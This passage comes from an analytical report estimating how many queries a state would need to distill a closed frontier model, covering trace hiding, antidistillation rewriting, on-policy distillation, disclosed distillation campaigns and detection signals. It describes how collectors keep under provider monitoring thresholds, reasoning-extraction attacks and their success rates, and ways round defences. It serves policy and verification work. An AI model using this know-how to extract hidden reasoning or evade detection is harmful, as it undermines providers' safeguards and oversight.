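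| Competition maths (s1) | 1,000 | 1,100 if chosen first | 5 million | AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0% |
| Repairing one project's code | 8,000 | 230,000 to 460,000 | 115 to 230 million | level with its teacher |
| Repairing Python projects in general | 5,000 | 520,000 to 1.05 million | 260 to 520 million | 40%, against its teacher's 58% |
| Repair and terminal work together | 100,000 | at least 500,000 | under 1.5 billion | 54% on repair, 26% on the terminal |
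| Contest programming | 737,000 | 737,000 | 5.5 billion | 62%, against its teacher's 66% |

A student can learn a way of working from little teacher output when it already has the knowledge it needs or can find it in the text it is given. High-level contest programming takes a lot of teacher output by any measure, although choosing only hard problems could cut the total several-fold. Agent work takes many requests but fairly little written text. A provider would see about as many requests for general software repair as for contest programming, but about a twentieth as many written tokens.

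The 17,906 attempts used for SWE-smith would average 49 a day over a year, about what two small software teams might run. The traffic would also look like ordinary work, because many paying customers use these models to fix bugs in repositories.

Broad knowledge that is new to the student probably takes the most teacher output to transfer. A state that needed it might do better to train its student on textbooks and papers than to buy the same facts from a provider one answer at a time.

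## What the teacher reveals, and how that changes the number of queries

Most of the training sets described so far came from teachers that returned their full reasoning. The s1 recipe worked because Google's API returned Gemini's reasoning trace with each answer, and R1 and QwQ are open models whose traces anyone can read. As of late 2026, closed frontier models return less of their reasoning, so a state may need more queries for the same gain.

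| Output | What it gives the student | Closed frontier models, late 2026 | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | the result and a finished write-up | yes | yes |
| Summary of the reasoning | the main steps, without the detours and checks | sometimes | yes, on request |
| Full reasoning trace | an example of working at length | generally no | yes |
| Token probabilities | the alternatives the teacher considered at each position | generally no | yes |

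GPT and Gemini generally expose only text, according to *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *SODA* (2026) says the same of GPT-5 and Claude. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, closed APIs also stopped returning reasoning traces, which is one reason developers turned to open teachers. People collecting teacher output have sometimes recovered hidden traces anyway.

A teacher generates just as many tokens when its reasoning trace is hidden. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, Gemini generated 92 million tokens, of which 83 million were reasoning and only 9 million were the comments needed for the run. A provider that hides its traces can log all 92 million tokens, but the customer receives only about a tenth of them.

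### Answers with and without the reasoning

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, measured what traces are worth. Their teacher was Qwen3-235B, an open model with a reasoning mode that users can switch off. It answered every prompt twice, once in each mode, and they trained separate students on the two sets of answers. These are average scores after training on 1.3 million general prompts:

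| Student | Open-ended maths, short answers | Open-ended maths, traces | General multiple choice, short answers | General multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

For the same number of queries, training on traces helped in nearly every case. In open-ended maths, a 3B student trained on traces beat a 14B student trained on short answers.

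Boizard and colleagues are still sceptical of traces, which are 5 to 20 times longer than short answers and take correspondingly more computing to train on. With a fixed computing budget, a developer usually does better to train a larger student on short answers. Traces are worth the extra computing mainly on open-ended tasks, and for students with at least 7 billion parameters. A state trying to stay unnoticed has more reason to limit its requests than its computing, because the provider can count the requests but can't see how much computing the student uses. Traces are therefore worth requesting even when training on them takes a lot of computing.

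The student doesn't need a trace for every prompt. Students got most of the benefit of traces when they trained on short answers first and on traces for only the last 25% to 50% of the examples. For the general set, 25% is about 325,000 traces. A state might therefore combine traces from an open model with short answers from a closed one, although Boizard and colleagues used a single teacher for both.

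Their experiment may overstate how much hiding traces hinders distillation. The short answers came from a teacher that hadn't reasoned first. A closed model reasons and then withholds the trace, so its answers should be right more often. But correct answers may not be enough to improve the student. When Li, Cao and colleagues cut each QwQ trace down to its final write-up, the student was worse at maths after training than before.

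For some skills, the teacher's reasoning trace hardly matters. Adding it to legal summaries improved the students' coverage by about a point at most. In agent work, a provider can hide the reasoning between actions but has to reveal the actions, because the customer's software carries them out.

### Rewriting the trace

A provider could also show a version of the trace that people can follow but students learn less from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that removes the teacher's self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that led to it. People can still follow the reordered text, but a student trained on it learns to state results before working them out. A small model can do the rewriting, which adds about 4% to the computing the teacher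 already uses.

Ding and colleagues trained students on original and rewritten versions of the same traces. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond.

| Student | Traces | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17,000 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
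| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 |

The losses of 6 to 12 points weaken distillation but don't prevent it. The 32B student still scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, far above what other studies measured for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before distillation. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 12.3%. Guha and colleagues measured 15.0% for the same model without training, so rewriting may have eliminated its entire gain on that test.

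In the table, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned less from 114,000 rewritten traces than from 17,000 originals, so with this defence a collector would need more than 6.7 times as many traces to train this student equally well. Even more traces may never make up the difference, since going from 17,000 to 114,000 rewritten traces added only 1.3 points. The comparison is approximate because the two datasets contain different questions.

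The rewritten trace still contains the reasoning, so a collector with a capable model of its own might be able to turn it back into something closer to the original. Ding and colleagues also describe two earlier defences, Antidistillation Sampling and DOGe, which change how the teacher generates text or retrain the teacher. Those had been shown to work only on students with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

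Rewriting might also help inspectors. Words associated with self-talk made up 2.9% of the original traces and 0.4% of the rewritten ones, and a simple word count identified 88% of rewritten traces with 1% false alarms. Ding and colleagues suggest that a student trained on rewritten traces would be recognisable too. An inspector able to query a suspect model could look for the same pattern, but finding it would be weak evidence, because training on any tersely written solutions might also produce it.

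### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the company that later released Inkling, describes a simple version:

1. The student attempts a problem, and the software records the probability it gave each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and returns the probability that it would have given each of those tokens.
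3. The software scores each token by comparing the two probabilities.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The updated student then makes new attempts.

In the notation used earlier, with $P_T$ for the teacher's probability, the score of the token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log P_T(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t}) - \log P_S(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t};\, \theta)$$

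If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 90%, the score is +0.6. Each token gets a score, so an attempt of 5,000 tokens produces 5,000 scores, while ordinary RL gives one for the whole attempt. As in RL, the student also gets corrections to its own mistakes.

This can greatly reduce the number of prompts. Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, reaching 60% on AIME 2024. It extrapolated that reaching 70% with more SFT would take about 2 million prompts in total, or 1.6 million more. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 more. The student made four attempts per prompt, so the teacher scored about 307,000 attempts. On-policy distillation therefore needed about 21 times fewer additional prompts than SFT, but only about 5 times fewer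 requests to the teacher.

In a more extreme test, the student trained on 5,120 of its own scored attempts at a single maths problem and came close to its teacher's AIME score. The teacher was a copy of the student that had been trained with RL, so the student had relatively little to learn.

A state can't do this with a file collected in advance, because the attempts that need scoring don't exist until the student produces them. It also can't do it in this form with a closed model whose API returns only text. An open teacher avoids both problems, but the student can then learn only capabilities that open models already have.

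### Several teachers, and why a stranger may be a poor one

Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation to combine their own models. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) made three copies of a student and used RL to specialise one each in maths, instruction following and software repair. They then trained the student on its own attempts, with the relevant specialist scoring each one. This closed 94% of the gap between the student and its specialists. The student reached their level after about 25,000 attempts at instruction following and 30,000 at software repair. RL on all three subjects together needed 150,000 to 180,000 attempts in each to come close.

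Plain SFT on the specialists' text closed 82% of the gap. It matched on-policy distillation on AIME 2025 but scored 45.8% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.4% for on-policy distillation. So the teacher's probabilities seem to add more in long agent tasks, where a student can drift into situations its teacher would never have reached.

The results depended heavily on the specialists being close relatives of the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger model, the student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below the 54.5% it had before distillation. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, the score fell below 1%. Even if a closed provider started returning probabilities, a student that isn't closely related to the provider's model might not be able to use them well this way.

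### Fifteen probabilities instead of 151,936

Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, found that a provider that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens gives away almost as much as one that returns the full list. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to match the probabilities of Qwen3-4B on 536,000 stored reasoning examples. The student scored 47.4% on MMLU-Pro when trained on probabilities for all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, and 47.7% when trained on only the top 15 at each position.

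The 15 most likely tokens are enough because they held at least 99% of the teacher's probability at 93% of positions. The shortened probability lists for the whole dataset took up 116 gigabytes, so a collector could store them and train a student later without the teacher.

The cutoff depends on the model. With a pair of Nvidia's Nemotron models, 131 probabilities worked, but students trained on 13 or 26 failed to mark the end of their reasoning. All the Qwen3-1.7B students scored lower than before distillation, so the experiment shows only that a short list works as well as a full one, not how many fewer examples either needs than plain text.

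On-policy distillation can work when the teacher reveals even less. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes combining seven specialists using only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. Ma and colleagues also got slightly better results with that single probability than with the teacher's top 64. A provider therefore has to withhold all probabilities to keep them from helping a distiller.

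### The teacher as grader

A closed teacher can still judge a student's attempts in words. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude this way. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. For each maths problem, GPT-5.2 wrote four answers, compared them with eight attempts by the student, and wrote 4 to 12 criteria. It then marked each attempt against the criteria, and the marks were used as RL rewards.

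If every answer, list and marking takes one request, the number of queries for $P$ problems, $m$ teacher answers and $n$ student attempts per problem is

$$\text{queries} = P\,(m + 1 + n)$$

This run takes 13 queries per problem, or about 221,000 for its 17,000 problems. More than half of them are for grading the student's attempts. Doubling the number of attempts per problem would add another 136,000 queries for the same problems. Because grading queries increase with the number of attempts, they can become very numerous in the long RL runs that Lambert considers necessary.

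The student, Qwen3-4B, improved from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024 with its reasoning mode off. Most of the gain probably came from getting it to use an ability it already had, since it scored 70.4% before this training with reasoning on. The same method raised that score by only 5 points, to 75.4%.

When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with an open teacher, Qwen3-30B, the student reached 63.3%, nearly as high as with GPT-5.2. For competition maths, then, a state would gain little by sending its grading to a closed provider. It might gain more in fields where open models can't distinguish good work from bad, but these experiments don't cover those fields.

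Because the teacher was open, Hong and colleagues could also compare written grading with on-policy distillation from the teacher's probabilities. Written grading matched the probability-based method's best AIME 2024 score after 1,600 problems instead of 15,400. Hiding probabilities is therefore a weak defence if the teacher still provides written grading. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the probability-based methods may have underperformed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that one of them scored higher in its original paper, which used different training data and test settings.

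Zhu and colleagues had Gemini comment on the student's mistakes instead of grading. The student then recomputed the probability of each token in its attempt with the comment in context, and training penalised the tokens that had become less likely. This corrects particular tokens without using any probabilities from the teacher. Qwen3-1.7B's average on six maths competitions rose from 7.8% to 25.0%, compared with 15.8% after RL without Gemini and 8.0% after SFT on Gemini's answers. In coding, the comments added only about a point over RL alone. The maths run used 187 million Gemini tokens, about half input and half output. The output is about 20 times the length of s1K.

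A collector can avoid querying the teacher repeatedly by training its own grader. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat once. They then trained a grader to tell these from the student's answers and rewarded the student for fooling it. On ordinary chat requests, a 7B student trained this way scored about as well as a 14B student trained on the same answers with SFT. Sounding like the teacher appears to help less in solving problems. When Hong and colleagues tried the method on maths, it added only about 3 points on AIME 2024.

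### How many more queries each restriction costs

| What the provider does | Increase in needed volume | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the trace and returns the answer | not measured | 21 points lower in open-ended maths for a 7B student with the same number of queries |
| Returns a summary of the trace | not measured | – |
| Rewrites the trace | more than 6.7 times | one 7B student, two datasets |
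| Returns 15 probabilities instead of all | none found | two pairs of Qwen3 models |
| Withholds all probabilities | about 5 times in requests, 21 times in prompts | one extrapolated SFT curve |
| Withholds probabilities but agrees to grade | possibly none | one comparison in maths |

Boizard and colleagues didn't vary the number of short answers, so their results don't show how many more a student would need to make up for hidden traces, which is the most important figure here. The earlier curves can't provide it either. If short answers improved a student by 11 to 14 points per tenfold increase, as OpenThoughts3 traces did on AIME, making up 21 points would take roughly 30 to 90 times as many. At the 5.4 points per tenfold increase that Llama-3.1-8B gained on MATH-500, it would take several thousand times as many.

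Hiding reasoning traces matters most for skills that open models lack, such as research-level physics. To distill those skills, a state would have to train its student on final answers alone, and nobody has published how many answers that takes.

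## What volumes providers have noticed

Since February 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for campaigns to collect their models' outputs. The smallest involved about 16,000 requests and the largest more than 151 million. The only actors the providers named were Chinese AI companies, but a state would send much the same kind of traffic, so these campaigns are the best available evidence of what volumes providers notice.

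### The disclosed campaigns

Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which published its first set in February, accused Alibaba in June, and published a much larger set in September. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives the dates and counts for the Alibaba accusation. Google's figure appears in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's comes from Downing (2026), *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

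| Provider, month in 2026 | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | not named | not given | over 100,000 | not given | reasoning |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | part of 24,000 | reasoning, grading |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds | agent work, coding, vision |
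| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | part of 24,000 | coding agents, tool use |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | agent work, software |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | chat and coding sessions |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | two pools, the first of nearly 5,000 | reasoning, software, long tasks |
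| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day stretch | reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day stretch | reasoning, grading |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given | reasoning |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, in part | from early July | 16,000 | 4,000 | hidden reasoning |

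The two Alibaba counts overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Together they imply between 151 and 180 million exchanges from 22 April to the end of July.

Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period. Even if all the exchanges from that period fell within the overlap, at least 122 million remain for the eight weeks from 6 June, an average of 2.2 million a day. Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use in June and July, or Anthropic later recognised earlier traffic that it had missed.

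DeepSeek's traffic seems to have grown even faster. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have sent the 150,000 exchanges from the February disclosure in just over four hours. But by July, both DeepSeek and Moonshot were passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so an unknown share of the later traffic was ordinary users' questions rather than prompts written to collect training data. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 such customer requests in one ten-day period.

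OpenAI's figure is narrower than the others because it counts only requests that tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

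OpenAI has since tested how much a student gains from the hidden reasoning by training copies of the same model either on full reasoning traces or on the summaries and final answers that customers see. According to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, the copies trained on full traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

### How much text the exchanges contained

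Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, the February exchanges of Moonshot and MiniMax total 150 to 400 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied the same rate to Google's 100,000 prompts and got 1 to 2.5 billion tokens.

The low end of that assumption suits long written reasoning, since answers averaged about 5,400 tokens in DeepSeek's own training set and about 11,600 in OpenThoughts3. But Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted agent work. If each exchange matched the hypothetical agent task, with about 30,000 tokens read and 500 written, Claude would have processed about 490 billion tokens over the 16.4 million exchanges but written only 8 billion. The Interconnects estimate would then be about right for the tokens processed, but roughly 20 to 50 times too high for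 the tokens written.

The next table gives the tokens written, in billions, under two assumptions: 500 per exchange for agent work and 5,000 for long answers.

| Campaign | At 500 per exchange | At 5,000 per exchange | At the Interconnects rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| DeepSeek, February | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| Moonshot, February | 1.7 | 17 | 34 to 85 |
| MiniMax, February | 6.5 | 65 | 130 to 325 |
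| Alibaba, May to July | 76 | 755 | 1,510 to 3,775 |

Alibaba's figure is probably well above the first column, because it added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic hasn't said enough about the others to choose between the columns. Interconnects points out that the February post doesn't specify whether the exchanges came through the API, the chat application or Anthropic's coding tool.

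The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange and fits the lower columns better. The phrase is too loose to rely on much, but at the Interconnects rate, the February campaigns alone would total hundreds of billions of tokens.

CNAS builds on the high estimate to argue that even a third of the February tokens would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 by orders of magnitude. It uses Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1. A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times that figure. DeepSeek's share was also far below a third. Its 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens even at the highest estimate of tokens per exchange, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data.

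Many exchanges also produced no new training text. In most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June, Zhipu sent captured reasoning back through Claude to have it cleaned up. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Alibaba had it help with research on model design. Moonshot saved at least some of the customer exchanges it relayed, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The number of training examples a campaign produced is therefore at most its exchange count, and probably well below it.

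### Exchanges per account

Collectors usually hide their identity by spreading requests over many accounts and buying access through resellers. The number of exchanges per account measures how busy each account looked to the provider.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, June | 0.77 to 3 million | 10 | 273 | 280 to 1,100 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | 1 | over 3,500 | up to 860 |
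| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 45 | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | 6 |

The range for Zhipu comes from two counts. Its system for cleaning reasoning traces handled 770,609 exchanges, while Anthropic attributed a total of over 3 million to the company. The higher rate assumes that this total came entirely from the 273 accounts.

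On Alibaba's busiest day, its average account sent a request about every 100 seconds around the clock, which no human user would do. But the lower rates are unremarkable. A developer who runs eight of the hypothetical agent tasks in a day sends 320 requests, about twelve times the daily average for Alibaba's accounts between April and June and more than fifty times the daily average for Moonshot's.

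Some accounts were busier than these averages suggest, because few lasted the whole period. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in the February campaigns, others replaced them within hours. If a typical Alibaba account lasted two of the 45 days, it sent nearly 600 requests a day.

For the other campaigns, only totals are available. The three February campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account over an unstated period. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges went through "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 per account on average. The accounts in OpenAI's case averaged four extraction requests each, too few for anyone to have identified them by how much they used the service.

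### How large the campaigns were beside ordinary traffic

Anthropic's accounts of the campaigns don't include Claude's total traffic, so we can't calculate each campaign's share of it. The table instead shows how much traffic Claude would have to handle each day for a campaign to make up 1% of it. The last column compares each campaign with the hypothetical larger company from earlier sections, whose agents run 235 tasks and send 9,400 requests a day.

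| Campaign | Exchanges per day | 1% of traffic if the daily total is | Equivalent number of larger companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 300 million | 320 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 1.6 million | 164 million | 175 |
| DeepSeek, July | 864,000 | 86 million | 92 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 250,000 | 25 million | 27 |
| Zhipu | 200,000 | 20 million | 21 |
| Xiaomi | 20,000 | 2 million | 2 |

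Alibaba's traffic would have been large for a single customer of any provider, but Xiaomi's would not. In the same September report, Anthropic describes a fraudulent dating service that used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages from invented profiles in two weeks, or 169,000 a day. Anthropic banned the service's operators for deceiving users, but their instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. One consumer app of that kind sends nearly as many requests as Zhipu did and eight times as many as Xiaomi.

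Interconnects wrote in February that even the first three campaigns accounted for only a small part of the synthetic data that developers generate through American APIs. If so, a provider has many customers who collect model output in bulk, and most of them are probably not hiding anything.

A campaign of a given size also makes up a smaller share of a service's traffic as the service grows. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told Congress in February that ChatGPT was growing by around 10% a month. At that rate, its traffic would double about every seven months, and the campaign's share would halve.

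### What gave the campaigns away

CNAS sorts the evidence a provider can use into four kinds, and the published cases include examples of each.

| Kind of evidence | Examples from the campaigns |
|---|---|
| What the requests ask for | near-identical prompts, a few valuable skills, attempts to extract reasoning |
| Who registered and paid | shared payment methods, similar registration details |
| Where the traffic came from | linked network addresses and infrastructure |
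| How use changed over time | synchronised timing, a sudden switch to a new model |

Repetition and narrow focus seem to have mattered most. High volume became suspicious only because the requests were so alike and the accounts acted together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, and thousands of customers might write something like it. Tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

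DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. The operation was small, at 150,000 exchanges, and according to Interconnects it was very likely the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. Anthropic still traced the accounts to specific researchers. Timing exposed MiniMax, which moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release and ran its campaign on a schedule that matched its public product plans.

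In some cases, Anthropic's partners had also seen the same people behaving the same way on their own services. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, and Just Security treats that disclosure as corroboration.

Much of this evidence, however, concerns who sent the traffic rather than how it was first noticed. Metadata that matches an employee's public profile can identify a company once someone is looking at the right accounts, but Anthropic reveals much less about what prompted anyone to look. A verifier also couldn't count on the same clues against a government programme, which might have no product launches or public staff profiles to compare with the traffic.

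The smallest numbers come from attempts to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI's case involved 16,000 requests. Anthropic found that one laboratory had made just over 12,000 requests, each using a different method to get Claude to reveal its reasoning, before using the methods that worked in a larger campaign. Few ordinary customers ask for hidden reasoning, so each such request gives the provider far more information than another bug fix or maths problem would.

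Better protection of the reasoning makes this kind of collection easier to notice as well as less productive. In OpenAI's internal tests, the average success rate of extraction attacks fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Collecting 1,000 traces would take about 1,850 attempts at the first rate and 500,000 at the second. A collector who found one reliable method would need fewer, since the average includes many attacks that never work.

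### What the American agencies tell companies to watch for

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring three patterns of use:

- more traffic than the number of subscriptions would lead a provider to expect,
- new accounts that go straight to their maximum allowance,
- throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary of the advisory in a cybersecurity publication, lists more signs of distillation: groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies consider such volumes far beyond legitimate use.

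That is convincing for millions of queries but not for thousands. Testing a model on MMLU-Pro takes about 12,000 exam questions, and SuperGPQA has 26,500. One run of SWE-bench Verified, at 29 steps for each of its 500 tasks, takes about 14,500 exchanges, all about fixing bugs in open-source Python projects. Each of these routine tests produces about as many requests as the extraction attempts that OpenAI counted. SecureWorld itself warns that providers could mistake benchmarking or a large business customer for a distillation campaign.

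eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that volume alone can't establish malicious activity, because large business workloads produce some of the same signals. Mistakes have a cost for customers too. The agencies suggest quietly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that each false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know.

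### Campaigns missing from the figures

The disclosed campaigns are not a representative sample of all distillation, because a provider can report only what it detects. Suppose there are 100 small campaigns of 10,000 requests each and 10 large ones of 10 million each. If a provider detects 5% of the small campaigns and 90% of the large ones, it would know of five small campaigns and nine large ones. Most of the campaigns it knew about would be large, even though 91% of all campaigns were small.

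Providers then choose what to publish. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert campaign, so its reports would leave out a collector who wanted only a few thousand answers. OpenAI has been banning thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts a week, according to 凤凰网, but it has published a request count for only one campaign. The 16,000 requests in that case are the smallest campaign total that a provider has made public, but providers may have detected smaller campaigns.

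The totals also don't show how soon a provider noticed a campaign, because they include all the traffic it eventually attributed to that campaign, from both before and after it became suspicious. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, but the count still reached 13 million exchanges. It had identified Alibaba's activity by June, yet millions more exchanges followed, partly because Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. An inspector relying on a provider's logs might learn of a campaign only after the collector had enough output.

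Some collection never appears as a campaign. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations had reached Anthropic as ordinary use by other people. Developers also don't see all the use of their own models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, CNAS explains, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. CNAS expects the true volume of distillation to be far larger than the disclosed figures.

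Individual counts could also be too high. Lawfare reports that the resellers' customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba. If a provider attributed every request from a mixed group of accounts like this to one company, it would overstate the size of that company's campaign.

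Outsiders can't check for either kind of error. SCSP describes the figures as unverified allegations by providers and as lower bounds that cover different periods. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls against China, whose government rejects the accusations. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's interpretation of the traffic, but the level of detail makes it unlikely that the large campaigns were imaginary.

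### Did the campaigns need to be so large?

Anthropic says distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't name a study or give a number of exchanges. If that's right, the companies took more than they needed for a useful gain, and a collector with a narrower aim could stop much sooner.

The statement's meaning depends on which campaign Anthropic used as the comparison. The smallest campaign total in the September report is Xiaomi's, at 400,000 exchanges, and the finding is important if Anthropic meant fewer than that. If it meant fewer than Alibaba's 151 million, almost any published experiment would qualify, including the whole SWE-smith collection, which took about a million at most.

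Public results make the stronger reading plausible. Training on SWE-smith's smaller set of 500 trajectories more than quadrupled the student's score on SWE-bench. At the rate estimated earlier for the full set, producing those trajectories would have taken 52,000 to 105,000 exchanges, at most about a quarter of Xiaomi's traffic. But that student started as a weak agent, whereas the accused companies were trying to improve some of the strongest models in China. Anthropic hasn't said which kind of student its own research used.

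## A worked estimate for a state, and what a monitor would see

A state that wanted to distill a closed model would need to know how many requests to send, and an inspector would want the same number. Two multiplications give a rough answer:

$$\text{queries} = \text{examples kept} \times \text{queries per example kept}$$

$$\text{tokens written} = \text{queries} \times \text{tokens per response}$$

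The inputs are too uncertain for a single figure, so the table gives low, middle and high cases for each of three goals. The first is a narrow gain that makes a strong open student much better at one kind of reasoning problem. The second is broad ability in reasoning and coding. The third is agent skill close to the teacher's.

| Goal | Case | Examples kept | Queries per example | Tokens per response | Queries | Tokens written |
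|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Low | 1,000 | 1.1 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 million |
| Narrow | Middle | 5,000 | 2 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80 million |
| Narrow | High | 7,500 | 8 | 12,000 | 60,000 | 720 million |
| Broad | Low | 800,000 | 2 | 8,000 | 1.6 million | 13 billion |
| Broad | Middle | 1 million | 3 | 8,000 | 3 million | 24 billion |
| Broad | High | 1.2 million | 4 | 8,000 | 4.8 million | 38 billion |
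| Agent | Low | 25,000 | 58 | 500 | 1.45 million | 0.7 billion |
| Agent | Middle | 100,000 | 80 | 500 | 8 million | 4 billion |
| Agent | High | 500,000 | 270 | 500 | 135 million | 68 billion |

The low narrow case is the number of queries s1 would have needed if its questions had been chosen before any were sent to Gemini. The middle case assumes five times as many examples, at the planning figure of two queries each. The high case assumes the teacher is often wrong and the state keeps only one answer in eight, which takes 60,000 queries, about as many as s1 actually used.

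For the broad goal, 800,000 examples is the size of DeepSeek's dataset and 1.2 million is the size of OpenThoughts3. The number of queries could be somewhat lower than the table shows, because Guha and colleagues kept every answer and so needed only about 1.2 million queries for OpenThoughts3.

For the agent goal, each example is a whole trajectory, so the queries per example are the attempts per trajectory multiplied by the exchanges per attempt. The low case assumes two attempts of 29 exchanges each, and the middle case assumes two of 40. The high case uses a dataset the size of Pi and colleagues' and SWE-smith's rate of 3.6 attempts for each one kept. It also assumes that every attempt runs to SWE-smith's limit of 75 steps. These figures are the least certain in the table because it's unclear whether any of these volumes would be enough for a student to match a frontier teacher. Pi and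 colleagues' student still trailed its teacher by 11 points after training on 490,000 trajectories.

### Cost and share of traffic

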